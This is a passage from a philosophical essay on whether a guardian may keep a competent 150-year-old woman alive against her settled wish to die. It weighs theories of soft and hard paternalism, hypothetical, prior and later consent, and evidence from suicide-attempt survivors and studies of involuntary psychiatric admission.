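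A patient's answers might vary. Feinberg imagines a patient who asks to die every afternoon, when he is calm, and takes it back every morning, when he is depressed and weeping over his lack of courage. Feinberg admits that his theory does not yet settle cases like this. Mara gives the same answer on good days and bad ones. If she wavered like Feinberg's patient, her guardian would have a reason to wait and try to understand why.

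Once she has passed all these checks, a soft paternalist has no reason left to hold her. Her guardian can still argue with her and beg her to stay, which Mill thought proper when someone is about to harm herself. He can also ask for a new assessment if something changes, for example if she falls ill or a close friend dies. He may not confine her between assessments in case the next one turns out differently, because he would be acting on a doubt he has already resolved. None of this obliges him, or anyone else, to help her die.

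The guardian may still be convinced that Mara is wrong. In Clark's play, an independent psychiatrist testifies that Harrison is capable of making the decision and, when asked, says he thinks it is the wrong one. Feinberg sees no contradiction in this, because the decision is Harrison's even if it is unreasonable. The guardian also cannot support his case by predicting that Mara will one day be glad he stopped her. Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, agrees that later approval does not make an intervention soft. If young people voluntarily choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, banning cigarettes for the sake of their older selves overrides a voluntary choice.

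Arneson thinks that overriding such a choice is sometimes right. He calls it fanaticism to forbid paternalism even when the good at stake is enormous and the interference slight. This is a serious objection to Feinberg, and it could support briefly holding a capable person even after the doubts about her choice have gone. But it is not enough to justify Mara's guardian, because keeping someone alive for centuries against her will is not a slight interference.

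## Hard paternalism defended by hypothetical consent

If Mara passes every check on whether her choice is voluntary, her guardian can keep her alive only by appealing to hard paternalism. He can still try to connect it to her agreement. Several philosophers have argued that people would accept some interference even with their own voluntary choices, and that this helps make the interference permissible. They disagree about who has to agree and what the agreement covers, and what each would allow in Mara's case depends on those differences.

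### Insurance against oneself

Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill's *On Liberty*. (He is not the Dworkin who wrote about hypothetical contracts.) The first is that people usually know their own interests best, so interference usually does more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against paternalism, since it allows exceptions. The second is that being able to choose is valuable whatever a person chooses. Gerald Dworkin thinks this argument, though it sounds absolute, leaves room for interference that protects someone's ability to go on choosing.

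To find out how much room there is for paternalism, he asks what protection against themselves rational people would accept. They know that they are sometimes ignorant, irrational or weak-willed, so they would be prudent to take out what he calls "social insurance policies", which let the state restrict them in certain situations. Because this would give the state nearly open-ended power, they would also insist on limits. The case for insurance is strong when a decision is far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, such as taking a drug that destroys the capacity for reasoned choice. He also includes decisions that people make under extreme psychological pressure, and those whose dangers they do not properly understand or appreciate.

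Suicide is irreversible, and he believes people usually decide on it when they are not thinking clearly and calmly. Even so, he sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban. They would accept an enforced waiting period, like the one some couples must go through before a divorce. He also imagines a board made up of a psychologist and someone the applicant picks, though he admits the idea is far-fetched. The board would have to meet and talk with the applicant, but she would not need its approval. If no such arrangement proved practical, he thinks we might have to conclude there should be no restriction at all.

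He adds two safeguards for all paternalistic laws. The authorities must prove the danger to a high standard, because it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. They must also use any alternative that does not restrict liberty, even if it is expensive or inconvenient.

Under this scheme Mara would have to wait and talk, and she has done both for ten years. Her guardian might answer that the insurance is meant to preserve her ability to choose, which requires keeping her alive. But Gerald Dworkin stopped at a waiting period even though he was considering a decision that ends all choosing. The idea of insurance helps to explain why, since a sensible buyer considers what a policy could impose on her as well as what it protects. Someone who does not know whether she will one day face a passing depression or a settled wish to die has much to gain from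 a delay of some months and little to lose. With a policy of permanent detention, she would risk centuries of a life she did not want.

Ronald Dworkin's objection still applies, since nobody has bought the policy. Gerald Dworkin partly anticipates this by pointing to people's consent to a system of elected government that may protect them in limited ways. That consent is more real, but an unelected guardian cannot rely on it.

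### Agreeing to a rule and agreeing to an act

Rawls also treats paternalism as a kind of insurance. In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people in the original position adopt principles to protect themselves in case their reason or will fails them in real life. Others may then act for a person as she would act for herself if she were rational, but only when she cannot look after her own good because her reason and will have evidently failed or are absent. The intervener must follow the principles of justice and the person's own settled aims, so far as these are not irrational. If he does not know her aims, he must secure primary goods, the things anyone would want whatever else they wanted. He must also be able to argue that she will accept his decision once she develops or recovers her rational powers, although Rawls uses an example of forced conversion to show that her acceptance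 is not enough.

Donald VanDeVeer's "principle of hypothetical individualized consent", from his book *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), concerns one person and one act. An intervener may interfere with a generally competent person if she would validly consent to it, supposing that she knew the relevant circumstances and that nothing substantially impaired her normal capacities for deliberation and choice. The word "normal" makes the test modest, because the person is assumed to keep whatever imprudence she usually has. VanDeVeer doubts, as Chwang notes, that anyone can consent to something that has already happened, so on his view her later thanks would be a poor substitute for this test.

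Someone can choose voluntarily and still choose badly by her own values. Danny Scoccia argues in *Paternalism and Respect for Autonomy* (1990) that interfering with such a choice can be compatible with respect for her autonomy if she would consent to the interference were she fully rational. In *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Phipps-Morgan (2012) describes this imagined consent as based on what would maximise the person's welfare, and thinks it can justify overriding an autonomous decision in only a few cases.

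| Proposal | Who would agree | To what | Under what condition | Result for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Dworkin | Rational people in general | A policy, in advance | Knowing that they may make grave mistakes | A waiting period, and then her own decision |
| Rawls | People in the original position | A principle, in advance | Not knowing their own particular aims | No intervention unless her reason or will has evidently failed |
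| VanDeVeer | Mara | This act | Informed and not substantially impaired | No intervention, because she is already in that condition and refuses |
| Scoccia | Mara | This act | Fully rational | Intervention only if a fully rational Mara would consent to it |

A driver can vote for a speed limit and still object when the police stop her for breaking it. Policies are meant to apply even when the people they protect disagree. So a guardian who relies on a policy does not have to show that Mara would agree to what he is doing today. But he does have to show that people would accept the policy before they knew how they would turn out, including those who would one day have a settled wish to die.

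If the hard paternalist relies on Mara's hypothetical agreement to this act, his claim must be true of Mara herself. VanDeVeer's test does not help him, because it removes only ignorance and impairment. Nobody has found either in Mara, so under the test she would say what she says now. Rawls's principle does not help him either, for a similar reason, and it is closer to soft paternalism than its place in this debate suggests. Even if Mara's reason did fail, Rawls would have her guardian consider her settled aims before what people in general want.

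Scoccia's proposal is the only one of the four that might permit what the guardian wants to do to a competent and informed adult. The guardian would have to show that Mara is mistaken about what serves her own values. He would also have to show that a fully rational Mara would agree to being forced, not only that she would choose to live.

### Who decides what is rational?

The condition "if she were rational" raises the same suspicion as "if she reflected", namely that the guardian has built his own values into it. Phipps-Morgan raises a related worry about Rawls, who held that to act autonomously is to act on principles that people would consent to as free and equal rational beings. She objects that this definition makes autonomy depend on the content of a decision and ignores how the person reached it. By that standard most people, and perhaps everyone, would lack autonomy.

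One reply is to require only that a person's choices fit together. Gerald Dworkin describes a driver who knows exactly how dangerous it is to travel without a seat belt but says that the inconvenience of fastening it outweighs the risk. The driver has ordinary plans and commitments and no taste for danger. Gerald Dworkin thinks this weighing is irrational. He predicts that we could find inconsistencies in it, and that after a serious accident the driver would admit the inconvenience had not been so bad. Gerald Dworkin says that he neglects his own seat belt too, but that he weighs the risk as other people do and then ignores the result. He finds paternalism easier to defend in his own case than in the driver's, because making him buckle up does not impose a value he doesn't already hold.

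He is more hesitant about a Christian Scientist who refuses a transfusion. Avoiding "impure substances" may matter more to this man than going on living, and it is hard to say whether we can make sense of the idea that he gives the wrong weight to one of them.

Mara's guardian could also look for inconsistencies, pointing out that she takes care when crossing the road and has started a translation that will take her twenty years. These facts are worth raising with her, since she may not have noticed how much she still plans for. But while the driver would obviously rather put up with a seat belt than with a broken spine, Mara could make her attitudes consistent by abandoning the translation, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer life. The guardian also can't appeal to a later admission of error, like the driver's after the accident, because if Mara dies she won't be there to make one.

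He could instead admit that his idea of a rational choice includes some values and argue that nearly everyone shares them. Phipps-Morgan takes this approach to welfare, using a list of capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks any good human life requires. The list includes being able to have good health, live a normal human lifespan, and reflect critically on how one plans one's life.

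The list helps the guardian less than he might hope. At 150, Mara has lived far longer than the normal lifespan Nussbaum had in mind, although people in Mara's world may no longer consider that lifespan normal. More importantly, a capability is an ability to do something, and having one does not oblige anyone to use it. Nussbaum remarks that a person with plenty of food can always choose to fast. Medicine that can halt aging gives Mara the capability of a very long life, but her guardian requires her to use it.

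### Does consent justify any paternalism?

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, thinks this strategy is mistaken in looking to consent to justify paternalism. His example is Billy, a four-year-old who will eat only ice cream. Billy's father refuses to give him any until he has finished his vegetables. Billy protests, but nobody thinks his protests make the rule wrong. If Billy had been persuaded and agreed to eat his vegetables first, his father would not have been treating him paternalistically. Husak concludes that if a person actually consents at the time, there is no paternalism to justify, and that a lack of consent does not count against paternalism that is otherwise justified.

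What justifies paternalism, in his view, is that it is reasonable. Five things make the father's rule clearly so:

- It interferes very little with Billy's liberty.
- Its aim, his health, is obviously valuable.
- It is likely to achieve that aim.
- Billy is in a poor position to decide well.
- His father has a special relationship to him.

Husak thinks paternalism is harder to defend the fewer of the five features it has and the more weakly it has them, but he does not insist that every justified case have all five. He is willing to grant that rational people would agree to paternalism with these features. If so, they would agree because it is reasonable, which is the pattern Enoch's Transitivity Argument describes.

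Mara's guardian does badly by these criteria. Holding a healthy, informed adult for centuries is an extreme interference, and she is in a good position to decide for herself. He can claim that life is valuable and that he can prolong hers, but if she continues to find it worthless, prolonging it may not benefit her.

Billy is a doubtful model for adults, however, since his refusal may carry no weight only because he is four. Enoch's patient with a fear of needles is better evidence, because only his waking refusal makes treating him questionable. Husak's criteria can only partly explain this. Treating a man who is awake and resisting is more intrusive, but his refusal seems to matter even if the doctor could treat him without his noticing.

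Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that scholars and policymakers should stop defending hard paternalism by appeal to consent. He thinks most such arguments are either incoherent or lack moral force. Husak's point about Billy shows how this can happen. If a person agrees at the time, paternalism has hardly anything to override, and if her agreement is imaginary, it is unclear why it should have any force. Pope allows that a few arguments avoid this problem, but says they do so by ultimately appealing to what is good for her. *The Duty Against Paternalism* reaches a similar verdict while opposing paternalism, defending the freedom of children and animals as well as rational adults. It treats the conviction that we may be paternalistic towards those who do not consent as a consequentialist one, based on good results.

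Pope is not an opponent of hard paternalism. He wants its defenders to weigh the benefits against the loss of liberty openly. In his dissertation, Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, gives seven conditions that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.
2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
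3. Her autonomy interest in what she wants to do is either low, or high but irrational.
4. No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, would achieve the aim.
5. The restriction is very likely to work.
6. The harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes.
7. It restricts her no more than necessary.

The third condition matters most in Mara's case. Few interests could be higher than her interest in deciding whether to go on living, so her guardian would have to show that it is irrational, even though her choice is substantially autonomous. The dispute about rationality therefore remains even if he stops appealing to hypothetical consent. Without that appeal, he can no longer present his answer as hers. He also has to count the harm of keeping her alive against her will for as long as he does so, which he could leave out when he relied on a prediction about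 what she would agree to.

This way of weighing things influenced even Feinberg to some extent. In *Harm to Self* he held that a person's right to decide takes absolute priority over that person's own good. Pope points out that by the end of the fourth and last volume of the series, Feinberg had conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy.

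### Arneson's case from welfare

Arneson defends hard paternalism without appealing to consent. Feinberg held, broadly, that a person's good depends on what she most basically wants. If her good is only that, it seems plausible that her right to choose should always take priority over it. Arneson thinks that some things are worth having whether or not a person wants them, and that anyone can be mistaken about what they are. If so, coercing someone away from a bad life can make his life better, even when he chose the bad life voluntarily.

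Arneson also raises a question of fairness. Some people are worse at making decisions through no fault of their own, so on average their lives go worse. They have the most to gain from sensible paternalism, while good choosers have little need of it. Arneson suggests that a strict right against paternalism benefits people who are already better off at the expense of the vulnerable. The argument is strongest for general rules, such as a ban on a drug that brings long misery for a brief pleasure. It is weaker when one person has power over another, because the people others most readily call bad choosers are often the least able to resist a mistaken judgement.

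Arneson's main example is Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult". Tom has suffered a disappointment, such as losing a job he coveted or a romantic partner, and wants to die to express it. He is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he will get over it if he lives. In real life, anyone who met Tom would have strong reason to doubt that description and keep him safe. Arneson stipulates that it is true to show that Feinberg's theory would then give Tom a right to die, a result he thinks is badly wrong.

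Arneson explains what has gone wrong by appealing to a duty to make something worthwhile of one's life, for oneself or for others. Being alive is normally a precious opportunity, and a person is its trustee, as a landowner should be a steward of the land. Even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would have a duty not to throw his life away for a frivolous reason. The duty is vague, and Arneson would consider coercion only when someone is failing egregiously to fulfil it. In grim circumstances or extreme old age, the opportunity loses value and the duty weakens, until the duty disappears and death can be a blessing.

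This argument supports Mara's guardian better than any of the appeals to consent. Arneson says the duty fades as people become infirm and approach death, but Mara, at 150, is neither infirm nor near death. If the next century offers her as much as the last one did, her opportunity is as valuable as ever.

But she differs from Tom in ways that matter to Arneson. She is not acting on a frivolous reason, and she has held to her decision for ten years. She may also have fulfilled the duty long ago, since a person who has spent 150 years doing good for herself and others has hardly wasted her life. Arneson wrote about lives that end anyway, so he did not need to say whether the duty can be completed or continues for as long as medicine can extend a life. This remains unclear, and if the duty does continue, people in Mara's world could never fulfill it.

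Arneson also holds that autonomy is a key part of a good life and that a life spent under other people's orders will not be good for the person living it. The guardian could reasonably hope that a year of resistance would give way to many years that Mara valued, but that hope is weaker after ten years of refusals. So Arneson's theory might support making her wait while she tried something new, if strong evidence showed that it would help. It could support keeping her alive indefinitely only if a life she rejects, under a guardian she cannot escape, would still be very good for her.

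### Binding oneself in advance

A person can also actually consent to paternalism in advance. Gerald Dworkin thinks paternalism is relatively easy to justify in the case of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Odysseus may say he has changed his mind, but that is the change he wanted them to guard against.

Agreements like this are stronger than imagined ones. The person has decided for herself, and others can read what she agreed to without guessing. She has also chosen who may restrain her and named the danger she fears. When she later objects, her helpers can truthfully tell her that they are doing what she asked.

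Some American states give gamblers a similar power. When Husak wrote, New Jersey let them ban themselves from its casinos for at least one year, for five years or for life, and they could not lift the ban during that time. If they got in and won, they forfeited the money. Husak imagines Smith, who chose a lifetime ban and years later tells a casino manager that he has overcome his problem and would like to place a modest bet. Feinberg would hold Smith to the ban. In his view, if someone fully voluntarily gives up the right to change his mind, the earlier choice "must continue to govern".

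Husak thinks this takes personal sovereignty too far. Smith may have signed in haste, or to please a wife who has since left him, and he may be at least as competent now as he was then. People are also bad at predicting what they will want in different circumstances. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, then cling to life if they become disabled. Husak's explanation is that people may judge a condition better once they are in it. Mara's guardian might cite the same example as evidence that people underestimate how much they will want to live, but Mara is judging a condition she is already in.

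Husak goes further, arguing that the earlier agreement makes no difference in itself. He compares Smith with Jones, who is exactly like him but never signed anything, and thinks the manager should treat them alike. He also imagines that Eric gives his car keys to his friend Jill before a party and tells her not to return them if he gets drunk. Patricia, who is just as drunk, has merely mislaid hers, and Jill finds them. Husak thinks Jill should keep both sets. He suggests that prior consent seems important only because it is evidence that the person has a problem, shifts the burden of proof, and entitles friends to press their case harder.

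The party is a convincing example because both guests are drunk, so Jill has enough reason to keep the keys whatever either of them said beforehand. The casino example is less convincing because neither gambler is clearly impaired. Banning Jones for life when he never asked for it seems worse than holding Smith to a ban he chose, and Husak admits that even he finds his thesis counterintuitive. He also allows that Smith's request might create a special relationship, giving the casino a standing it lacks with Jones. That would matter a good deal in Mara's case, because she never gave her guardian that standing.

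Suppose, though, that at 40 she had signed a statement asking him to keep her alive whatever she might say later. This would support him far better than a guess about what she would say on reflection, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it bound her. Feinberg's principle implies that it would if she had fully voluntarily given up her right to revoke it. Sun would let her revoke it. Dougherty would give priority to her present dissent so long as it is well-formed, and a calm refusal that has lasted ten years seems well-formed.

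The statement would also be much broader than Odysseus's request. He foresaw one influence on his mind, and his sailors had to resist him only until the ship had passed the Sirens. Mara's statement would cover every reason for changing her mind, including good ones, and it would never expire. A narrower version would be easier to defend. She might have asked her guardian to keep her safe for six months if she wanted to die soon after a bereavement, and then to accept her answer. If he held her for those six months over her protests, he would have a good claim to be carrying out her own decision, but he would have to let her go afterwards.

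## Later gratitude as evidence of what a person would have agreed to

Mara's guardian might predict that she will thank him one day, since some people who survive a suicide attempt say they are glad to be alive. He might argue that her later approval will justify keeping her alive, because approval is a form of consent even when it comes afterwards. Or he might treat her approval only as evidence for premise 1, that she would agree if she reflected. The second argument could succeed even if the first fails, because approval can reveal a good deal about a person's attitudes without giving anyone permission.

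### The thank-you theory

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone suggested that patients who refuse to enter a psychiatric hospital may later be grateful that doctors overruled them. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, credit him with naming this the "thank you" theory. Stone had in mind patients with a severe illness that doctors could reliably diagnose and treat, and that kept them from accepting treatment. He had a reason to expect gratitude because treatment would remove the cause of the refusal. Mara's doctors have found no such illness, so her guardian needs another reason to think she will change her mind.

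The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, interprets the theory modestly. He thinks that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve of forced treatment, this may show that it was reasonable to impose it. Their later consent suggests that their earlier refusal deserved less weight than it seemed to at the time, though it does not cancel that refusal.

### Can approval afterwards justify the act?

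Others have given later approval a larger role. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of it, and Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977. Most philosophers had abandoned subsequent consent by the time Chwang defended it. He argues that each standard objection applies equally to consent given beforehand, which everyone accepts.

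One objection is that subsequent consent makes the rightness of an act depend too much on luck. Suppose someone holds a man back from an unsafe bridge, confident that he will approve, and lightning kills the man before he can say so. It seems odd that the lightning could make the rescue wrong. Chwang replies that we can judge an act either by the facts or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we go by the facts, prior consent also depends on luck, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation she refused. If we go by reasonable expectations, neither the surgeon nor the rescuer did anything wrong.

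The comparison with the surgeon is less useful to Mara's guardian. The surgeon does nothing wrong because she reasonably believes that her patient has not refused, whereas the guardian knows that Mara has. Chwang also accepts that, if reasonable expectations are what matter, the justified expectation of consent makes the act permissible, not the consent itself. The guardian would then be using a prediction that Mara will consent to override her present refusal.

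A person might also approve of an intervention and later regret it. Chwang points out that people change their minds before an intervention too, and that the latest answer is not always the one to follow, for example when someone says no while sober and yes while drunk. He admits that it is hard to say which answer should count. If Mara approved at 160 and came to regret it at 170, her guardian would need a reason to prefer the approval other than that it came later than her present refusal, since the regret would come later still.

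Chwang makes an exception for sex. A man who forces himself on women because he expects them to approve afterwards is still a rapist. He reasons that when something so intimate is at stake, a person's dissent can outweigh consent she gives at another time. Chwang does not say what makes sex special, and whatever it is may well apply to forcing treatment into someone's body or deciding whether her life continues. If it does, Mara's refusal would fall under the same exception.

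Even without the exception, Mara's guardian would have to predict that she would not mind his decision, because Chwang's test is whether she minds, not whether she is grateful. She could come to love her life and still mind that he had imposed it on her.

### Approval that the intervention produces

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives a reason to doubt that later approval is enough. He imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs conscientiously. Rawls thinks nobody may put them through the process against their wishes, even though both would approve in the end.

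The example also shows that a person's thanks are weaker evidence of what she would have agreed to the more likely she was to give them anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the guardian thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara would agree on reflection. Suppose also that 80% of people who would agree say thank you afterward, as do 20% of those who would not. If Mara thanks him, the chance rises to 80%. But if keeping people alive involves a process that makes everyone grateful, her thanks leave it at 50%.

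Chwang agrees that approval produced by brainwashing does not count, because brainwashing bypasses a person's own reasoning. But he warns against rejecting every approval that an intervention helps to cause. Parents teach children the values by which the children later judge their upbringing, and most do nothing wrong by this. He leaves others to work out exactly which causes are acceptable. The man at the bridge is an easy case, since he can consider what he now knows about the bridge and decide whether the rescuer was right.

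Psychiatric treatment is harder to classify. If a woman's depression lifts and she is glad that doctors kept her safe, the treatment helped to cause her approval, but that alone does not show that it changed her values. Her approval is good evidence that she would have agreed to it if it fits what she cared about before she fell ill, if she can explain it, and if it lasts once she no longer depends on the people who treated her. It is weaker evidence if she has learned that patients who express gratitude go home sooner.

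Mara's guardian controls where she lives and whom she meets, and he may have centuries to make her more content. The more he could shape her attitudes, as an AI system might, the weaker her eventual approval would be as evidence about the woman who refuses now.

### Dax Cowart

Later approval can also be partial. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned Cowart, then 25, over about two-thirds of his body. He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop the agonising treatment and let him die. A psychiatrist found him competent, but the doctors continued. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy, but he still maintained that the doctors should have respected his refusal. He said he would not want anyone to force him through the same treatment again, even knowing how his life had turned out.

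If doctors had asked Cowart only whether he was glad to be alive, his answer would have seemed to support what they did. But premise 1 is that a reflective Mara would agree to her guardian keeping her alive, and Cowart did not agree to the equivalent. His example is especially relevant because he had the kind of experience that a surgeon said Ms B lacked. He had lived through the treatment and the life that followed, and he still did not think anyone else should have made the choice.

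A hard paternalist can reply that Cowart was able to make this argument only because his doctors ignored his refusal, and that the good life they gave him outweighed the wrong they did him. Cowart's view does not refute this reply, but it means that the doctors would have to defend their treatment by appealing to the value of his life rather than his consent.

### What survivors say

Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) is the most cited evidence that suicidal crises pass. Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had stopped during an attempt between 1937 and 1971, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the belief that stopping someone only postpones her death. But Seiden measured survival, and a person may go on living for her children's sake, or because she is afraid of dying, without approving of what others did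 to her.

Henriques and colleagues (2005), in *Suicide Attempters’ Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide*, had data on what survivors felt. They reanalysed records of 393 people admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after an attempt between 1970 and 1975. The original researchers had approached these patients within a day or two of admission. The patients' reactions fell into three groups:

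- 140 (35.6%) regretted the attempt and were glad to be alive.
- 168 (42.7%) were ambivalent.
- 85 (21.6%) wished they had died.

The original researchers followed the patients for between five and ten years, during which 20 of them died by suicide. Eight of the 20 were among the 85 patients who had wished they had died. That is about 9% of that group, compared with about 4% of everyone else. After allowing for the length of follow-up, Henriques and colleagues estimated that the risk was 2.56 times as high for people who had wished they had died. With only 20 deaths this estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.06 and 6.34. Since the other 77 patients in the group did not die by suicide in those years, a doctor should take such a reaction as a reason to offer more help, but not as a prediction that the patient will die.

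These results are easy to overstate. Tarasenko-Struc cites roughly 78.3% of survivors as showing no "all-in regret" about surviving, which is the sum of the glad and ambivalent groups in the Philadelphia study. Someone with the opposite view could just as well add the ambivalent people to those who wished they had died, and report that 64% were not glad. A more recent overview, *Ambivalence model of suicidality*, gives similar proportions, with 35% glad, 36% to 43% ambivalent and 14% to 22% regretting that they survived. Ambivalence, the most common reaction, is neither gratitude nor a renewed refusal.

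The Philadelphia interviews also took place too early to measure lasting gratitude. Someone who is ambivalent two days after an attempt may be glad to be alive a year later, and initial relief may fade when a person returns to the problems she left. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years after their first attempt and found that suicides were still occurring near the end of that period. It cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who survive an attempt eventually die by suicide, with the highest risk in the first months and years. Most survivors do not die by suicide, but they may need support long after the crisis.

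In a survey of survivors that Tarasenko-Struc cites, 24% had deliberated for less than five minutes before the attempt, another 24% for between five and 19 minutes, and 23% for between 20 minutes and an hour. Some may have thought about suicide for years beforehand, but if most people act within an hour of deciding, the decision can pass during a delay of a day. That is a strong reason to intervene and stay with the person.

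How people are treated after the intervention matters too. *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* (2026) describes people who were distressed or angry that others had saved them, particularly those who still had suicidal thoughts. Poor treatment seemed to make this worse. One participant could not understand why the police intervened at all. Officers had said the participant was not a waste of time, but being arrested as a public nuisance seemed to prove the opposite. Rescuers who hope for gratitude have a reason to be kind, and they would still have that reason if no one ever thanked them.

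None of these surveys includes people who died. Those people may have had more settled wishes than the survivors, or they may have been just as ambivalent but less lucky. For a bystander deciding whether to step in, the people in Seiden's study are a better guide than survivors in general, because other people had stopped them. But people whom others manage to stop may be more ambivalent than those nobody reaches in time. The evidence for the thank-you theory is also one-sided, because a person kept alive can later thank those who overruled her, but a person whose refusal others respected has died and can't report that she still thinks they were right.

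### What patients say about forced admission

Gardner and colleagues tested the thank-you theory more directly. Between 1992 and 1994 they interviewed 433 patients, 293 voluntary and 140 involuntary, within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed roughly 270 of them again about a month after discharge.

Among the 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had originally accepted the need changed their minds. If patients had been revising their views at random, the difference would not have been so large. But some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily. Among those whom doctors had committed against their will, 61% still denied needing it.

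Many of the patients who changed their minds about needing hospital were still not grateful. Their feelings about being admitted stayed about the same, as did their ratings of how much others had coerced them and how fairly. This also counts against the idea that they changed their minds simply because their moods had improved, since a better mood should have softened all of their answers. Gardner and colleagues compare the experience to an ordeal that someone unjustly forces on us. We may believe it made us stronger without feeling grateful to the person responsible.

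This is a serious difficulty for treating later approval as consent, because many of these patients recognised that hospital had been necessary but apparently still minded how they got there. By Chwang's test, they had not consented. Cowart shared their attitude but expressed it unusually clearly.

In larger studies, patients judged the admission as a whole. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* used data from ten European countries and reports that 62.6% of 1,353 involuntary patients approved of their admission after three months. Approval was lower among those whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). About one in nine patients were still in hospital when interviewed and may have been less free to complain.

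*Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe et al., 2009) found less approval. A year after admission, 40% of the patients interviewed considered it justified, and 15% of patients had been involuntarily admitted again. The study started with 1,570 patients, but the researchers could interview only about a quarter of them a year later. The true approval figure could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every missing patient disapproved, to about 85%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the result depends on which patients were interviewed.

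*Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which the proportion of patients who later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial ranged from 33% to 81% across studies. Part of that spread may come from differences in the questions asked, since a patient can think that a treatment helped her and that forcing it on her was unjustified. In another study it cites, 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that they had been violated as a person during their care. The figure for voluntary patients shows that agreeing to enter hospital does not guarantee that a patient will accept what happens there.

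Katsakou and colleagues looked at the reasons behind these views. Patients who thought their admission was wrong believed that less coercive help would have been enough, and felt that the admission permanently threatened their independence. Ambivalent patients accepted that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have worked. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) reports similarly mixed views among people with long-lasting eating disorders, many of whom came to see inpatient or compulsory care as necessary but still viewed the experience negatively overall.

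Most people in surveys of forced admission did not want to die. Giacco and Priebe pooled data on 2,790 involuntary patients in 11 countries and found that only 13.9% showed at least moderate suicidality. A man admitted during a psychotic episode may later approve because he no longer believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. His approval is weak evidence of whether someone who wants to die will come to approve of being stopped.

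### Does forced hospitalization prevent deaths?

A patient's approval also cannot show that the intervention worked. She can compare her life now with her life before, but she does not know what would have happened if the doctors had let her go home. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines this question using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where doctors may hold people for up to five days if they judge them a danger to themselves or others.

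Comparing hospitalized patients with released ones would be misleading, because doctors try to hospitalize those at greater risk. Emanuel and colleagues instead relied on how emergency departments assign cases. Each doctor who becomes free takes the most urgent case waiting, so which doctor a patient sees is largely chance. Some doctors are much readier to hospitalize than others. Those near the lenient end of the range held 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end held 93%. If patients who happened to see stricter doctors later fared worse than similar patients at the same hospital who saw more lenient ones, hospitalization was the likely cause.

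The method measures the effect only on people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues call these cases "judgment calls" and estimate that they made up 43% of the 16,630 evaluations in their sample, conducted from 2014 to 2023. Without hospitalization, about 1.1% of this group would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalization raised that by one percentage point, nearly doubling it. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Emanuel and colleagues found that people lost work and earnings after hospitalization and that more of them used homeless shelters, which might explain part of the harm.

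The findings are preliminary, and the measure of self-harm includes accidental overdoses. They also rest on two assumptions that deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, considers doubtful. The first is that patients see doctors at random. Emanuel and colleagues found that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how likely their doctor was to hospitalize people, though unrecorded differences could remain. The second is that the doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalize. Nobody can test this fully. Different doctors take over on the psychiatric ward, which makes the assumption more plausible, but a doctor who rarely hospitalizes people might also be better at calming them or arranging care at home.

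Even if the result is right, it is not a reason to leave people alone in a crisis. It applies only to borderline cases, not to patients whom every doctor would hospitalize. The patients whom doctors released had also undergone an emergency evaluation, and nearly all patients leave with a referral to voluntary outpatient services. The evidence suggests that hospitalization, the more coercive response, did more harm in these cases.

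### Cholbi's three conditions

The philosopher Michael Cholbi draws a general lesson from evidence of this kind. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025) he criticises what he calls the Paternalistic Presumption, the view that when someone has suicidal thoughts, makes plans or acts on them, others have enough reason to prevent her death for her own good that the burden of proof falls on anyone who would hold back. Cholbi has moral reservations about paternalism but sets them aside. He grants that forcing help on someone could be justified in principle, and argues that in practice it must meet three conditions:

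1. The person must be likely to attempt suicide if nobody intervenes.
2. The measure must be effective, and more effective than measures she would accept.
3. The measure must make her life as a whole go better.

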